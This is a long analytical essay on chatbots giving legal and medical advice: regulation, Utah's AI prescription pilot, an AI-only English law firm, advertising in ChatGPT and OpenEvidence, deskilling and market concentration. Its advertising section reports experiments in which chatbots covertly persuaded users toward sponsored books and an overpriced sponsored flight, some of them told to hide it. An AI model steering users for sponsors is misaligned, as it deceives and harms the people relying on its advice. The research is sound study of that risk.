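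Such a law can easily stop a company from advertising a robot therapist, but it is much harder to apply to a general chatbot that people use both to find recipes and to talk through a divorce. Such bans may therefore push people from products built for mental health, which might have safeguards, to general chatbots that weren't built for it. It would be worth measuring how often this happens, because many of these people have no therapist.

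California took a narrower approach with AB 489, which has been in force since January 2026. It bars AI developers from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot can explain a blood test but can't use the title "Dr". *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill that would prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Legislators were advancing the bill when Nippon sued OpenAI.

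The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as posing as a lawyer. If a chatbot poses as a lawyer only when it claims to be one, the rule corrects a false impression but doesn't restrict the advice. It would then do little for Dela Torre, who by her own account knew she was using a tool for people without lawyers. If giving advice that only lawyers may give also counts as posing, the rule effectively bans chatbots from giving that advice.

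### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah, by contrast, let Doctronic, a health company, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions in January 2026. State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A patient pays $4, Medical Economics (2026) reports, and the system asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs before it recommends a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days.

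The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If that goes well, doctors review renewals shortly after the system issues them, and eventually they check only a random sample. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass difficult cases to a doctor. Doctronic reports to the state monthly, and the state can cancel the agreement.

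The state's medical board learned of the service only after it had opened. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the service to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". Officials refused the next day because doctors were still approving everything, and added in a footnote that the board should have held its discussion in public. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

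The doctors' objection is open to the same two readings as the old corporate bans. Doctors know what can go wrong with a renewal, but they also earn money from the appointments that a $4 service replaces. The board would have a stronger case if it could show how carefully doctors handle routine renewals now, because a busy practice may approve many of them without speaking to the patient. Waiting for an answer is also a risk for someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills.

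Results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor. So out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that the doctor would not have.

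That number would be trivial if the doctors mostly wanted a recent blood-pressure reading, but alarming if they had spotted dangerous drug interactions. The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also saw each case after the AI had assessed it, which may have made them more likely to agree. Two doctors working separately would also disagree on some renewals, but nobody has reported how many.

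According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. With a doctor approving each renewal, the lack of serious incidents is what one would hope for, and it is little evidence of how the later phases would go.

During the first phase, a licensed doctor is responsible for every renewal. Once the doctor sees only a sample, it is less clear who is responsible. Doctronic said at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI itself, which is more than the large chatbot companies have offered. The insurance was part of winning a state's permission, so it supports the fourth prediction more than it contradicts it.

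Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah has since extended the experiment to three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems have signed on.

### An English law firm run on AI

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, which handles claims of up to £10,000. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes Philip Young, one of Garfield's two founders, as a very experienced commercial litigator; the other founder is a quantum physicist.

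The regulator required checks on the quality of the firm's work. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and it may not suggest case law, which removes the most obvious opportunity for it to invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for whatever it produces, so clients can still complain about them, and the firm must carry insurance like any other. England applied its existing rules to the firm, whereas Utah waived rules for a company.

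Garfield says users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*. That is a little over £800 per claim started, though some claims are presumably still open. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that Garfield won its first trial in June 2026, when a freelancer was awarded £7,000 in unpaid fees. Nobody knows how many of the debtors would have paid after an ordinary letter, or how many of the claims had merit. Garfield's customers are creditors, and the people they sue may have no help at all. Garfield has talked of moving into housing repairs next, where it could work for tenants.

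England is also a useful comparison because it never reserved legal advice for lawyers, so anyone may advise a neighbour about a lease. The law reserves particular steps, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone else or speaking for them in court, and Garfield needed authorisation for those steps. An English court would therefore have no reason to ask whether ChatGPT practises law when it only answers a question.

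### Where permission still matters

The American rules look strict on advice, but in practice people meet resistance only at certain steps.

| Step | Whose permission it needs | What AI does there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewing a prescription | A doctor or other prescriber | Recommends renewals in Utah, with a doctor's approval in the first phase |
| Stopping a drug, or staying at home when ill | Nobody's | Advises patients freely |
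| Filing one's own lawsuit | Nobody's | Drafts a growing share of complaints |
| Acting for someone else in court | A court or licensing body | Prepares small claims in England, with solicitors answerable |

AI use follows this line fairly closely. Self-represented lawsuits in federal courts rose by about half between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years, while a state had to waive its laws before AI could renew a prescription. Courts also control who speaks in them. In March 2025 a man representing himself before New York appeals judges played a video in which an AI-generated avatar began his argument, though he could have read out the same words himself. The judges stopped the video immediately and scolded him for not having told them, Pierga writes.

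The fifth prediction has held up, with an amendment. Licensing rules slow people down only when somebody checks for a licence. Drafting a lawsuit for someone else without a licence is unauthorised practice in most states, yet chatbots do it routinely because court clerks don't ask who wrote the complaint. Pharmacists check who signed a prescription, but nobody makes a similar check before people get legal or medical advice.

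Where these checks fall also affects which medical mistakes can do harm. If a chatbot recommends the wrong new drug, a doctor or a pharmacist can still stop the patient from getting it. If it tells a patient to stop taking a drug, or to rest instead of going to hospital, only her own judgement and perhaps her family's can stop her from following the advice. The lawsuits by Scott Winters and by Bowen Wan's parents both allege mistakes of the second kind. That is the kind one would expect to see, but a few lawsuits can't show how common such mistakes are.

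Utah may soon provide a better test. If it lets the AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, which neighbouring states still require, researchers could compare renewals, missed doses and hospital admissions on either side of the border. Economists made a similar comparison between towns that Craigslist had reached and towns it hadn't.

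## Who pays for AI advice and for the expertise it draws on

Craigslist published no news, but it damaged local reporting by taking the classified ads that had paid for it. The sixth prediction was that control would gather in a few firms and that, if easy and profitable cases in law and medicine really do pay for other work, that work would shrink too. Advertising, which used to pay for newspapers, now pays for some chatbot advice.

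### Advertisements under the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, labeled ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries.

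Advertisers bid for the space in an auction, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. The system weighs each bid by how relevant the ad seems to the conversation, and the winner pays roughly the minimum needed to beat the runner-up. If two law firms with equally relevant ads bid $5 and $4, the first wins and pays about $4. OpenAI says advertisers never see the conversation.

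OpenAI has loosened its limits on ads in health conversations since it launched ads in ChatGPT. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it promised that ads wouldn't appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it ended its blanket block on ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Its *Ad policies* (2026) still bar ads when someone discusses a sensitive health condition that they, a relative or a close friend has, and in cases of housing instability or "urgent legal jeopardy". Under these rules, a tenant with an eviction notice shouldn't see an ad, but someone comparing blood-pressure monitors might.

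Approved American advertisers can include hospitals, health insurers, sellers of medical tests or dietary supplements and, since August, licensed lawyers, even those in personal injury. Prescription drugs aren't on the list, but "disease awareness campaigns" are, and drug companies often pay for those. Pennic (2026) reports in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* that a marketing business is already helping hospitals buy ChatGPT ads.

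Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it keeps ads out of sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes a July test in which ads appeared on 28.69 percent of commercial healthcare prompts. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were shopping questions and the company that ran the test, which sells ad-tracking software, didn't publish them. But shopping questions are hard to separate from sensitive ones. A woman who asks which iron tablets are gentlest on the stomach may be shopping, or she may be anaemic from internal bleeding.

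If OpenAI enforces its rules, the most serious medical questions bring in no advertising money. Ads beside conversations about recipes and flights help pay for answering them, much as used-car ads paid for newspaper reports on the council. This cross-subsidy is generous to people who can't afford a doctor, but it has the same weakness as the newspapers' version. A rival that took only the shopping conversations would leave OpenAI with the expensive questions and less money to answer them. OpenAI would then have a reason to count fewer conversations as sensitive.

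Poorer people probably see more of ChatGPT's ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on an audit in which four researchers set up 91 simulated accounts and found that those simulating lower-income users were more likely to be shown ads. Lower-income users also most often told KFF that they had asked a chatbot because they couldn't afford to see a professional.

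Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on its social networks, but has said it will leave out conversations about health, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026).

### Fees, lunches and clicks

Professionals have conflicts of interest too. A surgeon who charges for each operation earns more by operating. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more from a long dispute, and one who takes a share of the damages may prefer a quick settlement. The client can at least find out how each adviser earns money and allow for it.

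Drug companies' payments to doctors are closer to advertising, because a third party pays and the patient may never know. The Hospitalist reports that several studies have found these payments tend to increase prescribing and often raise costs. It quotes Dr. Fugh-Berman, who says doctors are wrong if they think they can accept meals or consulting fees without being influenced.

*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that advertisers become a second customer with more money than the user, and that AI developers will start to serve them instead. Newspapers also sold ads, and they limited advertisers' influence, though imperfectly, by separating the newsroom from the sales department. Many news sites have since blurred that separation. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) found that paid articles disguised as journalism most often promote health products.

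A chatbot company has less reason than a surgeon to recommend an operation, because it earns nothing from performing one. But advice that involves buying nothing, such as waiting a week to see whether a rash clears up, has no sponsor. A chatbot that favoured sponsors would also affect everyone who asks it for advice, while a doctor who accepts a lunch from a sponsor can affect only her own patients.

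### What a chatbot can do for a sponsor

No published study seems to have measured whether advertising has changed ChatGPT's medical or legal answers. OpenAI says advertising hasn't changed them, because the ads run on separate systems from the model. Experiments can show only what would happen if a company let sponsors influence the answers.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the best of these studies. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose an ebook to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they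 noticed no promotion.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

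Placing ads in the chat rather than in search made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring about ads that appear below an answer. Persuasion by the model itself made a large difference, and labels hardly reduced it. If a company ever lets sponsors influence the answer, a small "Sponsored" tag is unlikely to protect users.

People would presumably think harder about choosing a treatment than about choosing an ebook, which is cheap and may be about as good as the alternatives. They would also find it harder to judge what they got. Participants whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so asking patients whether they were satisfied with a clinic probably wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had steered them there.

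Models also follow gentler instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which a soft nudge from the operator led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. In the follow-up, on twelve models, a short request for a table stopped the steering, but users have to think to ask for one. Some steering would be harder to spot. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) points out that a chatbot could tailor its answers to an advertising strategy without openly mentioning a brand.

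Researchers could fairly easily test whether ads change ChatGPT's individual answers. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for tighter limits, so they could send the same medical questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. This test would miss a slower change in which OpenAI trained its models to hold more of the conversations advertisers like, because both sets of accounts would presumably get the same model.

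### Drug advertising follows the doctors

Advertising also pays for OpenEvidence, a tool that searches medical journals and answers doctors' clinical questions. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of American doctors use it and puts the company's value at $15 billion. In December, the company offered to integrate the tool with every American hospital's patient records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

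OpenEvidence says it shows a limited number of ads from vetted advertisers and keeps an "impenetrable separation" between them and its answers. No one seems to have tested this independently. Even if the ads don't affect the answers, they could change what a doctor prescribes, because she sees them while deciding. An ad is also worth more to a drug company when a doctor sees it than when a patient does, because patients can't write prescriptions.

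Drug advertising has long helped pay for medical knowledge. *Advertising in Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, Alladin and Chow, 2006) found that nearly all the ads in medical journals were for drugs. In a survey it cites, marketers rated those ads as highly as visits from sales representatives for announcing a new product. If drug companies move their journal advertising to OpenEvidence, the journals it searches could lose income, as newspapers did to Google. Journals also earn money from subscriptions and authors' fees, so they are less exposed than newspapers were. In 2025 the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* signed agreements to supply OpenEvidence with their articles, but the terms aren't public.

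### What easy work pays for

Hospitals use profits from some patients to cover losses on others, so they may cut unprofitable care when a rival takes the profitable patients. *Do Hospitals Cross-Subsidize?* (David, Lindrooth and colleagues, 2014) studied Arizona and Colorado, where new hospitals that treated only heart patients had opened. The general hospitals most exposed to this competition cut back on psychiatric, addiction and trauma care, admitting about one fewer such patient for every four heart patients they stood to lose.

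Craigslist took away classified advertising, which had helped newspapers pay for political reporting. A chatbot can't take away heart surgery, which can help a hospital pay for other care, but it can take questions about colds and rashes, which bring in little money for anything else. A family doctor who charges per visit may use quick visits to make up for long ones, and could lose income if the quick ones disappeared. English practices get most of their money per registered patient, so a patient who asks a chatbot instead saves them work.

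American doctors don't seem to be short of patients. A 2025 survey by the recruitment firm AMN Healthcare found an average wait of 31 days for a new-patient appointment in 15 large cities, up from 26 in 2022. Waits can also grow because there are fewer doctors, so visits may still have fallen. But a practice with a month-long queue can lose many easy visits before its income falls.

Law firms are more vulnerable, because clients' fees for routine work pay for the training of beginners. A junior lawyer who spends two years reviewing documents earns the firm money and may learn to recognize a bad contract. Fagan (2025), in *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law*, predicts that a 10 percent rise in productivity would lead an average big firm to employ 300 to 400 fewer associates (lawyers who aren't yet partners). That looks too high. If a tenth more productivity means about a tenth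 fewer associates, a firm would need at least 3,000 associates to lose 300, and hardly any firm has that many. Fagan's projection also allows for new work, some of it created by AI.

Hiring data don't yet show such a fall. The National Association for Law Placement reported that about 93 percent of 2024 law graduates had jobs ten months later, a record. But large firms choose recruits long before they start, so they made many of those choices when chatbots were much weaker. Fees haven't fallen either. Thomson Reuters' surveys show that big American firms raised their hourly rates faster than inflation in 2024 and 2025.

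Other occupations give more cause for concern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in payroll records that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other jobs. The decline was clearest among software developers and customer-service staff. Law firms' clients were resisting paying for beginners well before AI. In 2011 more than a fifth of corporate legal departments told the Association of Corporate Counsel that they refused to pay for first- or second-year lawyers on at least some matters, but firms kept hiring them.

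Free legal work depends less on fees from easy cases than one might expect. Big firms pay for theirs out of corporate work, and Congress funds much of legal aid. Legal aid also gets the interest on money that lawyers hold for clients, for example between a settlement and its payment. That income comes from routine business, but it fell by roughly three-quarters after 2007 because interest rates collapsed. Rates will probably continue to affect it more than chatbots do.

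Small law practices that depend on simple wills and uncontested divorces are still the most likely to be harmed by AI advice. Websites such as LegalZoom have competed for that work since 2001, and nobody seems to have published figures on how much of it has gone to chatbots. The share of federal cases handled by lawyers doesn't show this, because few of these matters reach a federal court.

### Skills that fade, and skills nobody learns

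Professionals can also lose expertise while keeping all their clients. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI highlights suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then used the AI for some patients and not others, depending on the date.

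The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that doctors who had got used to the AI's highlighting looked less carefully without it.

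The study was observational and the two groups contained different patients, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres recorded 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, nearly three-quarters more than in the first, and the busier doctors may have hurried. Detection with AI was also oddly low, at 25.3 percent, which is less than the same doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Either their skills had slipped so far that the AI made up for only half of the loss, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to pick up a bad habit.

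Evidence on beginners comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), research done at Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the group without it averaged 67 percent. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. The study was small and covered a single session, but a young lawyer who has AI draft every contract could well learn less too, and in ten years she will be expected to catch the AI's mistakes.

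### The website that taught its replacement

Programmers used to answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow for free, and AI companies trained models on the answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on the site fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to access, and to mathematics forums, where it was of little use at the time. Beginners and experienced users both posted less, so the site lost harder questions as well as easy ones.

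Stack Overflow had around 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025. It was already declining before ChatGPT, partly because its moderators had a reputation for closing newcomers' questions. In 2024 it began selling its archive to OpenAI and Google, which brings in money but doesn't give anyone a reason to write a new answer.

AI models have nevertheless become far better at programming while users were leaving the site. They can test their code by running it, so they need human answers less than they did. They can't check medical advice this way. A model can't discover a drug's rare side effect by reasoning alone, because somebody has to notice that a patient has reacted badly and record the reaction.

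Doctors publish case reports mostly to advance their careers, and a chatbot doesn't take that reward away. Law firms write free articles about new rulings to attract clients, so these articles, like Stack Overflow, depend on people visiting the site. If people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting the firm's website, the articles stop paying for themselves.

### Knowledge that never depended on customers

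The analogy with newspapers is weakest on funding. No public body was prepared to replace the advertising that newspapers lost, but legal and medical expertise draws on public and insurance money that does not disappear when someone asks a chatbot a minor question. Judges write their decisions on a public salary whether or not anyone hires a lawyer. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spends more than $45 billion a year, and Medicare pays teaching hospitals over $10 billion a year towards the training of new doctors. Insurers pay for most of the care in which doctors learn what works.

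Private publishers add their own material to court opinions, and courts may protect it. Thomson Reuters employs lawyers to write short summaries of the points in each case. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using these summaries to build a rival research tool. Ross appealed. If the ruling stands, publishers can charge at least some AI companies for such work, whereas newspapers mostly couldn't charge Google for headlines.

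Public funding has other weaknesses. In 2018 the American government shut down the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free database of treatment guidelines, because its funding had run out. In 2025 it cancelled thousands of medical research grants. Neither decision had anything to do with chatbots. Public records can also cost money to read. Fagan cites an estimate that the federal courts' online archive costs about $3 million a year to maintain and collects more than $150 million in fees.

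Guidelines also rest on less public research than their authority suggests. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* cites a review of 26 American heart guidelines in which only 7.9 percent of the recommendations had high-quality evidence. Many of the rest relied on the judgement of specialists, who develop it by treating patients and often have ties to drug companies. If AI weakened doctors' skills, the guidelines would therefore eventually get worse, and then so would the models that learn from them. That could take decades, and there is no sign of it yet.

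### How few companies

The evidence that control is becoming concentrated is stronger than the evidence that subsidised work is shrinking. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (Xie and Avila, 2024) gives economic reasons for the concentration. It argues that building a model costs a great deal and serving one more user costs almost nothing, so a company with a large market can spread the expense. Users also get used to one product, and their conversations help the company improve it. The paper understates the cost of serving users, since running a model for hundreds of millions of free users is expensive enough to need advertising. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for the year.

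ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than any newspaper had readers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that the AI industry has already consolidated under a few big technology companies and is now copying social media's business model. People can still switch AI providers more easily than residents of a one-newspaper town could switch newspapers. Salvi and colleagues easily found five leading models from five different companies.

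Doctors' tools also face competition, so a hospital that distrusts advertising can buy something else. Landi (2026) reports in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* that Doximity, a rival of OpenEvidence, had sold its AI to 165 health systems a quarter earlier and has formed a partnership with UpToDate, a reference work that hospitals pay for by subscription.

But the specialist tools may lose to the general ones. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered medical questions better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and of "irredeemable" errors in their methods. If the researchers are right, doctors and patients could end up asking the same few models, and a patient who checked her doctor's advice with a chatbot could be consulting the same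 source her doctor used.
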